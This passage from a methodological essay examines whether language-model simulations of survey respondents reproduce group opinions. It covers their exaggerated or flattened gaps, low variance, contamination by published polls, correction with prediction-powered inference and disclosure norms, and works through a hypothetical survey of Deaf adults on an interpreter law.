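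Chen and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in both surveys and all four models. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to 67% in simulated ones. The share of real people with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

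They also compared the most and least supportive subgroups on each question. Depending on the model, the typical simulated gap was 1.3 to 4.1 times the real one on the American questions and 2.0 to 4.7 times on the international ones. When Claude Sonnet gave single answers, it picked the wrong subgroup as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. On one question, about whether governments or individuals should provide for people, the real gap between education levels was less than 5 points, but the simulated gap was 74. Someone who used these simulations to find the part of a group that most wants a reform could easily campaign among the wrong people.

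The size of the exaggeration is less certain than its existence, because Chen and colleagues compared only about 100 simulated people per question with thousands of real ones. If 100 people fall into seven categories, the categories will explain about 6% of the variation by chance, even if they have no effect. The largest gap among several small subgroups also tends to be too big. The small samples could therefore explain part of the typical excess, but not a rise from 1.5% to 67%.

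Wang, Shan and Ku reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined 1,281 real gaps between groups in the Pew survey and 1,268 in the other survey, all of at least 5 points and too large to be due to chance. The typical simulated gap was about a fifth the size of the real one. On the Pew survey, the typical model reproduced 42% of the gaps as clear differences in the right direction and missed 55%. Across the two surveys, about one in nine of the gaps that the models showed were in the wrong direction.

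Real Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than white respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority. In simulated answers from seven of the eleven open models, the two groups were within 5 points of each other. Real Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring adequate retirement incomes, but in simulated answers from seven models, atheists said so more often.

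The typical model reproduced 76% of the gaps in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the gaps in attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%, so the respondents' other answers and profiles contained usable information about attitudes. Results were worst for religious and ethnic groups. For religion in the Pew survey, the typical simulated gap in attitudes was close to zero. This is discouraging for research on moral reforms, which mostly concerns attitudes.

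A model that simulates people's circumstances well may still misrepresent their experience of public services. Ratto found that on some questions, models' answers left out real differences between groups in access to services. A simulated Deaf sample might therefore understate how often Deaf patients go without an interpreter, which is one of their main reasons for wanting the law.

### Answers that follow the label

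A correctly predicted gap between groups does not show that a model has learned much from the individuals in its prompts. Wang, Shan and Ku tested this by combining each respondent's earlier answers with a different respondent's demographic profile. They grouped the predictions both by the profile in the prompt and by the real characteristics of the respondent who gave the answers.

Grouping the predictions by the profile reproduced 36% of the gaps in the Pew survey, compared with 12% when grouping by the respondents' real characteristics. If the model had relied mainly on the person's earlier answers, grouping by real characteristics should have reproduced more of the gaps. In reality, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the typical model's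 predictions, this gap was 51 points when grouped by the income in the profile and 2 points when grouped by real income.

Researchers often check a simulation by seeing whether it reproduces known differences between groups. A model can pass this check by giving every Deaf person the responses it associates with the word "Deaf". Those responses might still be accurate, but each person's earlier questionnaire answers would contribute little to them. The shuffled-profile test needs no new data, and it shows whether a twin's responses depend on those earlier answers as well as on the group label.

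### Why studies find opposite distortions

| | Chen and colleagues | Wang, Shan and Ku |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Demographic profile | Profile and eight earlier answers |
| Output | One answer, or stated probabilities | Model's own probability for each option |
| Gaps examined | All, including tiny ones | Real gaps of at least 5 points |
| Typical result | Gaps too large | Gaps too small |

When Wang, Shan and Ku left out the earlier answers, the models still flattened the gaps in the Pew survey rather than exaggerating them. They reproduced 40% of the gaps, about as many as before. The earlier answers had been a plausible explanation for the flattening because they give the model information besides the label.

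How researchers record a model's answers probably matters more, because the same model can understate or exaggerate a difference between groups. Suppose 65% of one group and 35% of another support a reform, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% for members of the first group and 45% for members of the second. Averaging those probabilities shrinks the real 30-point gap to 10 points. If each simulated person instead gives the more likely answer, everyone in the first group says yes, everyone in the second says no, and the gap grows to 100 points.

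The results from Pew's twins are consistent with this explanation. Like the simulated people in Wang, Shan and Ku's study, the twins had both a profile and earlier answers, but each gave a single answer. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. Single answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chen and colleagues found that demographics explained too much even when the models stated probabilities.

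Which gaps a study includes also affects what it finds. If the real gaps on two questions are 2 and 30 points, and a model produces a gap of 16 on both, a study of every gap would find that the model multiplied the first by eight and cut the second almost in half. A study of gaps over 5 points would find only the reduction. Both findings would accurately describe a model that fails to distinguish questions that divide the groups from those that don't.

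Ratto also found that models compressed differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. A researcher therefore can't correct a simulation by shrinking or stretching every gap by a standard amount. To find the direction of the error, the researcher has to test the simulation on the affected group, with similar questions and the same prompt and output that the final estimate will use.

Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem. In the five model families that Wang, Shan and Ku tested at two sizes, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the gaps in the Pew survey. But even the best models, including commercial ones, reproduced only about 60% of the gaps, compared with 82% for the statistical model. In Chen and colleagues' study, the more capable Claude model generally gave more weight to demographics than the smaller one did.

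### The spread within a group

On a yes/no question, the share of supporters determines how much people disagree, but the average on a rating scale does not. If everyone in one group chooses 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, while half of another group choose 1 and half choose 5, both groups average 3, but the first is indifferent and the second is deeply divided. Researchers can measure this difference by comparing the variance, or average squared distance from the mean, which is 0 in the first group and 4 in the second.

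Simulated people usually agree with one another more than real people do. In *AI as Respondent*, a 2026 conference paper, language models rated short descriptions of families. They got the direction of most effects right, such as higher ratings for families that communicate well, but the variance of their ratings was 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. It tested digital twins, which are models given a real person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers varied significantly less than people's on 94% of the outcomes, so a lack of detail about each person doesn't fully explain the problem.

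A suitable baseline is to assume that the group's opinions vary as much as the general public's. If that assumption is closer to the group's real variance than the simulation is, researchers should not use the simulation to claim that the group is united.

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson examined what these uniform answers contain in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). Their studies involved 3,200 people, 16 demographic identities and four models. They compared the answers models gave when asked to speak as members of a group with those of real members and of outsiders imitating members. For some identities, the models sounded more like the outsiders. The models' answers were also less varied than those of real members.

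Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the first problem to people rarely mentioning their own identity in what they write, and the second to training that rewards likely words. They suggest prompting the model with names common in a group instead of the group's label, and making the output more random, but found that these changes only reduce the problems.

A simulation that reflects outsiders' views of a group is especially misleading when outsiders are arguing for a reform on the group's behalf. The model could attribute to Deaf people the opinions that hearing supporters assume they hold, and the researcher would then present those assumptions as evidence that the supporters are right. A researcher can check for this by asking a sample of hearing people to guess what Deaf people think of the law. If the simulation is closer to their guesses than to Deaf people's own answers, it is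 reproducing the outsiders' view. The guesses are also a useful baseline, since a simulation that is no more accurate adds nothing to what outsiders already believe.

### Whole respondents

The most demanding test is whether simulated individuals resemble real ones. The first of its two versions is to predict each person's answers. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the table was right 59% of the time and no model did better. A slightly more sophisticated statistical method reached 62%. On the international questions, most of which use ten-point scales, the table scored 39% and the models between 17% and 28%. The models scored lower even when near misses earned partial credit.

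Twins based on a person's earlier answers use more information, but *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between a twin's answers and the real person's, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Park and colleagues' interview-based twins did considerably better on standard survey questions, so accuracy depends on both the information and the task.

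The second version of the test, which checks whether the simulation includes the kinds of people who exist, is more relevant to a reform. Kumagae and Kaneko's silicon samples failed this version, although they matched the answers to individual questions.

Two questions are enough to see how this happens. Suppose half of Deaf adults support the interpreter law, half trust interpreters to keep medical matters private, and the two opinions are unrelated:

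| | Real group | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the law, trusts interpreters | 25% | 50% |
| Supports the law, distrusts interpreters | 25% | 0% |
| Opposes the law, trusts interpreters | 25% | 0% |
| Opposes the law, distrusts interpreters | 25% | 50% |

The simulation gets both percentages right, but it has no counterpart for half of the real group. The missing people include those who support the law despite distrusting interpreters, and who might want stronger confidentiality rules. A researcher relying on the simulation would conclude that distrust explains all the opposition and that a campaign to build trust would win everyone over.

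When there are many questions, a researcher can measure this kind of coverage by finding each real respondent's closest match among the simulated ones and counting how many real people have no close match. The researcher should count each subgroup separately, since a simulation could match nearly all younger, university-educated Deaf people but few older ones who left school early. A simple baseline draws each simulated person's answers independently from the real percentages. In the example, this baseline would reproduce all four combinations and do better than the language model. To estimate the upper limit, the researcher can split the real survey in half at random and count how many people in one half have a close match in the other.

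### Published polls in the training data

Any of these tests can be too easy if the model's training data included published polls that contain the answers, a problem called contamination. The THESEUS results are consistent with contamination. Its estimates came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters ask the first two questions constantly, but party loyalty also predicts people's answers to them unusually well, so the difference could have arisen without any memorised polls. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* also raises the possibility of contamination in earlier favourable tests, which used a narrow set of known surveys and experiments.

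Contamination, where a model's training data includes the survey results it is tested on, makes successes harder to trust than failures. Training on General Social Survey results should make them easier to match, and Chen and colleagues argue that memorised results could not explain the failures they found. Published polls also report totals more often than results for small groups, so a model could match a national figure it had memorised without having seen any figure for Deaf respondents.

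The solution is to test the model on unpublished questions and record its predictions before anyone answers them. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this with 22 questions on subjects such as housing and walking. The predicted averages were typically off by 6% of the length of the scale, and 14 of the 22 were within 10%. This is good evidence that models can do more than repeat old polls. But the largest error was 37%, when the model predicted that residents walked a few times a week and their average answer was closer to a few times in the past month. The simulated people also agreed with one another too much.

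Repeating a simulation is not a substitute for testing it against real people, because repetition will not reveal an error that stays the same each time. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study by Steffen Jahn and colleagues that ran the same survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with both real and simulated people. The simulations became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing real people's answers.

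For the interpreter law, a researcher could write 20 new questions with Deaf people, on subjects such as hospitals, schools and privacy. The set should include questions on which Deaf people probably agree with the public and some on which they probably don't. Questions on which ordinary members of the group seem to disagree with well-known campaigners are particularly useful, because the campaigners have probably written more of the text that the model learned from. The researcher would save the predictions of the model and every baseline before surveying the group.

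Sampling error in the survey limits the precision of this test. With 200 respondents and evenly divided opinion, even a perfect prediction would appear to be off by about 3 points on average. For a gap between two subgroups of 100 people each, it would appear to be off by about 6. Beating the baseline by 1 point on a single question is therefore very weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, and beating it on most of the 20 questions is stronger evidence. If the simulation passes, the researcher should use the same model version and prompt for the real estimate, and write new questions before testing the next version, because its training data may include the results of the first test.

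## Combining a small survey with model estimates

A survey that tests a simulation can also correct it. Suppose a researcher gives a language model the profiles of 10,000 Deaf adults and has it predict how they would answer a question about the interpreter law, then interviews 200 Deaf adults chosen at random. The researcher can use the interviews to estimate the model's error and remove it from the model's total. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and it uses the same arithmetic as correcting machine-labelled posts.

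### The calculation

In its simplest form, the calculation is

corrected estimate = model's average over all profiles + average of (real answer − predicted answer) among interviewees.

Suppose the model predicts that 72% of the 10,000 support the law. For the 200 interviewees, it predicts 70% support, but 48% say they support it. The corrected estimate is 72 + (48 − 70) = 50%.

The interviews alone give 48%. The other 2 points are there because the model expects less support among the interviewees (70%) than in the whole group (72%). This suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too few of the kinds of people who support the law. But the model may be wrong about which kinds those are, so the researcher can give it a weight λ between 0 and 1:

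corrected estimate = survey result + λ × (model's average for everyone − model's average for interviewees).

A weight of 0 gives 48%, 0.5 gives 49%, and 1 gives 50%, so the model can't move this estimate by more than 2 points. If the model overestimated everyone's support by a further 10 points, both of its averages would rise by 10 and the corrected estimate would stay the same.

### What the model adds

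The model's contribution depends on how well it tells supporters from opponents, which researchers measure with the correlation ρ between its predictions and people's real answers. Krsteski and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate, which determines its margin of error, as

λ² × Var(predictions)/N + Var(answers − λ × predictions)/n,

where N is the number of profiles and n the number of interviews. With very many profiles, the first term almost disappears. The best choice of λ then reduces the second term to (1 − ρ²) × Var(answers)/n. This is the variance of an ordinary survey with n/(1 − ρ²) interviews, a number known as the effective sample size. For 200 interviews and evenly divided opinion, it gives these upper limits:

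| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 0.2 | 208 | ±6.8 points |
| 0.3 | 220 | ±6.6 points |
| 0.5 | 267 | ±6.0 points |
| 0.7 | 392 | ±4.9 points |

A correlation of 0.7 would nearly double the value of the interviews, but a correlation that high is unlikely for a disputed reform. The detailed twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* averaged only 0.20. The model also needs the same kind of information about all 10,000 people as it has about the 200. Twins built from two-hour interviews are more accurate, but interviewing 10,000 people for two hours each would take far more work than the few dozen short interviews it would save. For most groups, the profiles will contain little more than census characteristics.

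Giving a weak model full weight can make the estimate less precise than the survey alone. If ρ is 0.3 and the model gives yes/no answers that vary as much as real ones, 200 interviews combined with the model at full weight are only about as precise as 140 interviews without it.

### Results from 2026

Krsteski and colleagues tested this kind of correction on the three survey questions where uncorrected simulations had missed the real average by 35% to 86%. They used 100 people's real answers for each correction and set the weight with a formula, which was more reliable than using full weight. The average error fell below 5.5% for every simulation method. Fine-tuning on the SubPOP dataset had produced the worst uncorrected estimates but gave one of the best corrected ones, with an error of 3.5%.

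Most of this accuracy comes from the 100 people. The simulations increased the effective sample size by at most 14%, so combining them with 100 real answers gave an estimate no more precise than 114 real answers would give alone. By the formula above, a 14% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. The four models in the test were small, and stronger ones might add more.

Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, ask the model each question several times. Most methods use one answer per simulated person, which does not show whether the model would give the same answer again. Jiang and Liu feed all the repeated answers into a small program that learns from real people's answers how to adjust them. This reduced the error of the uncorrected model by up to 58% for average answers and up to 71% for individual ones. The 71% reduction was on an educational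 assessment of middle-school pupils, while the reductions on two surveys were 24% and 27%. The method lacks the guarantee that makes prediction-powered inference attractive. Jiang and Liu give a theoretical reason to expect improvement, but no guarantee for a sample of a given size. A researcher could still use the method's output as the predictions in the formula above and correct them with new interviews.

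### Dividing a budget

Model predictions are cheap, so even a small gain can be worth having. Suppose an interview costs £60 and all the predictions together cost £100. At a correlation of 0.3, the model adds the equivalent of 20 interviews, which would have cost £1,200. At 0.2, it adds the equivalent of about 8, worth about £500, which may not cover the time needed to set up the model.

The researcher also has to decide how many interviews to use for training the model and how many for correcting its estimates. The same answers can't simply do both, because a model looks more accurate on answers it was trained on. Krsteski and colleagues found that using most of the answers for correction gave the best results. The effective sample size shows why. If all 200 interviews are used for correction and ρ is 0.3, it is 220. If 150 are used for training instead, the remaining 50 give the same effective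 sample size only if training raises ρ to about 0.88, far above anything in the studies of individual answers.

Researchers can also use the model to help choose whom to interview. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* describes adaptive sampling, which concentrates interviews on people whose answers the model predicts with the least confidence. The researcher must still give every member of the group some known chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly. Adaptive sampling could save money, but a model may make confident, wrong predictions about people whom its training text stereotypes, so a good share of the interviews should still go to members whose answers it predicts with high confidence.

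### Whose answers the correction comes from

A correction works for the population that was interviewed, but it may not work for others. Suppose the researcher can't afford to interview Deaf people and uses a poll of the general public instead. The model predicts 70% support among the public, the poll finds 60%, and the researcher subtracts 10 points from every estimate. The estimate for Deaf adults falls from 72% to 62%, but interviewing them would have given 50%. Models often make different errors for different groups. In Smith's report, for example, Pew's digital twins did especially badly for Black adults and Republicans.

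The same problem can arise within the group, because opposite errors for younger and older Deaf people can cancel out in the total. So the researcher has to correct the estimate for each subgroup using interviews from that subgroup. With 100 interviews per age group, the margin of error is about ±10 points.

The guarantee also requires the interviewees to be a random sample of the group, or at least a sample in which the researcher knows each member's chance of selection. Suppose the researcher recruits 200 people through the campaign's mailing list, and 70% of them support the law. The model predicted 70% for them, so it appears to have no error, and the correction leaves its estimate for the whole group at 72%, with a reasonably narrow margin of error. The comparison misses the model's bias because the interviews are biased too. Weighting by age or education won't fix this, since people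 joined the list because of their opinion.

A random sample can go wrong in the same way if opponents refuse interviews more often than supporters do. *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media*, a 2026 statement by a committee of the European Survey Research Association, says that cheap online surveys have spread without enough scrutiny of their methods, and that people misuse terms like "representative". Adding a language model to such a survey makes it look more sophisticated but does not fix the problem.

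### The dispute over piloting

Many survey researchers think simulated answers are acceptable for trying out a questionnaire but not as evidence of what people think. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), comes close to this position, warning of serious risks when researchers use simulated answers for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploration. The task force considers models especially weak on marginalised groups, culturally specific ideas and emotionally charged topics, all of which are common in disputes over moral reforms. It also suspects that simulations are least accurate for the people who cost most to reach, who are the people researchers are most tempted to simulate.

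The polling firm Gallup has adopted a similar rule while investing in the technology. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter say that the firm won't use simulations for its published population estimates. Gallup has interviewed about 1,000 members of its panel in depth to build simulated versions of them with the company Simile, and early results for the general population were close enough for the research to continue. Marlar and Ritter see potential in pretesting questions and in modelling hard-to-reach populations. The second use is much riskier, for the reasons the task force gives.

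NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, summarises its position in the title *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. Lerner (2024), in *The Promise & Pitfalls of AI-Augmented Survey Research*, is enthusiastic about AI tools but argues that language models can't fully capture the nuances of behaviour that surveys exist to explore. Another NORC researcher, Huang, found in *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans* that written answers from models without fine-tuning looked plausible but differed from real ones in ways that make them less useful for designing and evaluating questions. Simulated answers may therefore be unreliable even for piloting, because they could fail to reveal that a question confuses real people. Fine-tuning helped considerably.

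Simulated pilots can also produce false positives. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison of model results with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Someone who used them to choose between two wordings might conclude that the difference matters when it doesn't.

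NORC does not oppose combining the two kinds of data. JSM's *Leah Christian* (2026), a statistics conference programme page, lists a talk that the NORC researcher co-wrote on integrating synthetic respondents with random panels of real people. Hullman and colleagues also defend such combinations. They argue that uncorrected simulations are suitable only for exploration, because a good match on earlier questions can't rule out systematic errors on a new one. Statistical correction with human data can support firm conclusions if its assumptions hold, though the gain may be modest.

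Companies that sell synthetic audiences want to go further, and some evidence supports them. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports on a study led from the London School of Economics and New York University. It compared one synthetic platform with seven online sampling services, which supplied 7,755 participants in the United Kingdom, and the results matched closely. A comment in Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* calls this a strong sign that researchers can trust the approach for exploratory work. But online panels are a weak standard because they can contain many bogus respondents, and close agreement on the British public is little evidence of accuracy for a small group within it.

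Better models won't resolve every objection. In *What is “Synthetic Sample”*, the survey firm Verian writes that simulations lack the "legitimacy" of real responses, especially when research informs public policy. Verian and NORC both sell surveys of real people, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Still, Deaf people could reasonably object to a law that cited their support when nobody had asked them, even if the estimate was right.

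Researchers studying an affected group can reasonably use simulations freely to draft survey questions, as long as members of the group then test the questions. Model estimates corrected with survey data are acceptable if the survey used a random sample of the group. Researchers shouldn't present uncorrected simulations as evidence of the group's opinion.

### What to disclose

AAPOR's Executive Council unanimously approved a revised code of ethics and put it to a vote of the membership (AAPOR, *Your Vote Matters*). The proposed text, dated June 2026, says that simulated people are not "participants" and requires researchers to identify answers from simulated people as AI-generated. It also reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people (AAPOR, 2026). Market researchers have a separate international code, whose 2025 revision covers AI and synthetic data,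 according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*.

Rothschild and colleagues divide disclosure into a required minimum and further details that other researchers need to repeat the work. For a study that combines interviews, posts and a simulation, the minimum is:

- what the AI did, such as labelling posts or predicting answers
- whether people checked its output, and how
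- how many human respondents there were.

The researcher should also report the model's name and version, the dates of use, the prompts and settings, any fine-tuning, known biases and the reason for choosing that model. If a company won't reveal some of this, the researcher should say so.

The task force advises against reporting how many simulated answers the model produced, because the number does not indicate their quality. However, one of its own sample statements begins with "500 synthetic responses". The task force also says that nobody can calculate a margin of error from synthetic responses alone. An estimate corrected with survey answers can have a margin of error because the interviewees are chosen at random.

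A study of an affected group should also report the definition of the group, the exact proposal, the languages and methods of the interviews, and the share of people who refused. If it uses posts, it should give the share of the group that wrote any and the labelling error rates for each language or dialect. It should also say who paid for the study and whether they had taken a side.

### One law, three estimates

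Suppose the researcher has also collected posts about the interpreter law. After correcting the labels and reweighting the authors, the results are:

| Source | Support | Whose views it records |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 48% | 200 Deaf adults chosen at random |
| Posts | 31% | 4,000 authors in a group of 100,000 |
| Simulation, uncorrected | 72% | Nobody's directly |

Averaging the three estimates is a mistake, even though the average here, about 50%, happens to match the corrected estimate. If a different model had produced 90%, the average would rise to 56% even though Deaf people's opinions were the same. Before seeing the results, the researcher should choose either the interview estimate or its corrected version as the main estimate.

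The next job is to explain the disagreement. The researcher checks that all three estimates concern the same people, proposal and period, then looks for errors particular to each source:

1. **The simulation.** It predicted 70% for people of whom 48% said yes. The interviews have therefore measured its error directly, and the 72% needs no further explanation before the researcher sets it aside.
2. **The posts.** Only 4% of the group wrote any. The posts and the interviews are compatible if about 49% of the people who never posted support the law.
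3. **The interviews.** Some opponents may have hidden their view from the interviewer. The researcher had guarded against this by giving a random half of the sample a private form. Support was 50% in the spoken or signed interviews and 46% on the forms. That 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is no evidence of concealment, but it can't rule out a moderate amount.

A published summary might then read:

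Interviewers asked a random sample of 200 Deaf adults about the law, and 48% supported it. A language model estimated support among all Deaf adults at 72%, but it overstated support among the interviewees by 22 points. Subtracting that error gives an estimate of 50%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unclear whether a majority supports the law. Support was 31% among the 4% of Deaf adults who had posted about the law.

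The summary should also give the shares who opposed the law, didn't mind or didn't know, because not all of the 52% who didn't say yes opposed it.

### When to report no estimate

Without the interviews, the researcher would have 31% from the posts and 72% from the simulation, and no good reason to prefer either. An honest researcher would then give no figure for the group, but could still describe the arguments in the posts and report that some Deaf people oppose the law, which refutes the claim that all of them want it.

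Even with a survey, the researcher sometimes shouldn't report a figure. Thirty interviews have a margin of error of about ±18 points, so a result of 50% could mean either a clear majority or a clear minority. The researcher should also withhold a figure if the interviewees were mainly one side's supporters, if the proposal changed after the interviews, or if people had good reason to fear answering honestly and no private method was available. A figure for a subgroup may also expose its members, since reporting that "two of the three Deaf doctors in the region oppose the law" could identify all three.

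It helps to write these rules down before collecting data. Otherwise a researcher who dislikes a result can find a reason to call it too uncertain to publish.

### Review by members of the group

Members of the group should be paid to review the draft before publication, in a language they use. For many Deaf people that means a presentation in sign language. Leaders of Deaf organisations know the history of the dispute, but many have taken a position on it, so the reviewers should also include ordinary members, some who support the law, some who oppose it and some who don't care. Researchers can look for these reviewers by asking interviewees if they would comment on the results.

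Reviewers can catch errors that no statistical check would reveal. In the invented study, they might notice that many of the hostile posts date from a week when a minister suggested providing interpreters by video link. The people posting were objecting to video interpreting, while the interviewees had probably pictured an interpreter in the room. The researcher would then relabel those posts as opposition to a different proposal and recalculate the 31%. The researcher would also need to review the interview question, which didn't specify which kind of interpreter the law would require.

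The researcher and the reviewers should agree in advance on what the reviewers can change. Reviewers should be able to correct explanations, ask for further analysis and remove details that put people at risk, but not suppress a figure because it embarrasses a campaign. If they still think a conclusion is wrong, the report should include their reasons next to it, in their own words if they wish.
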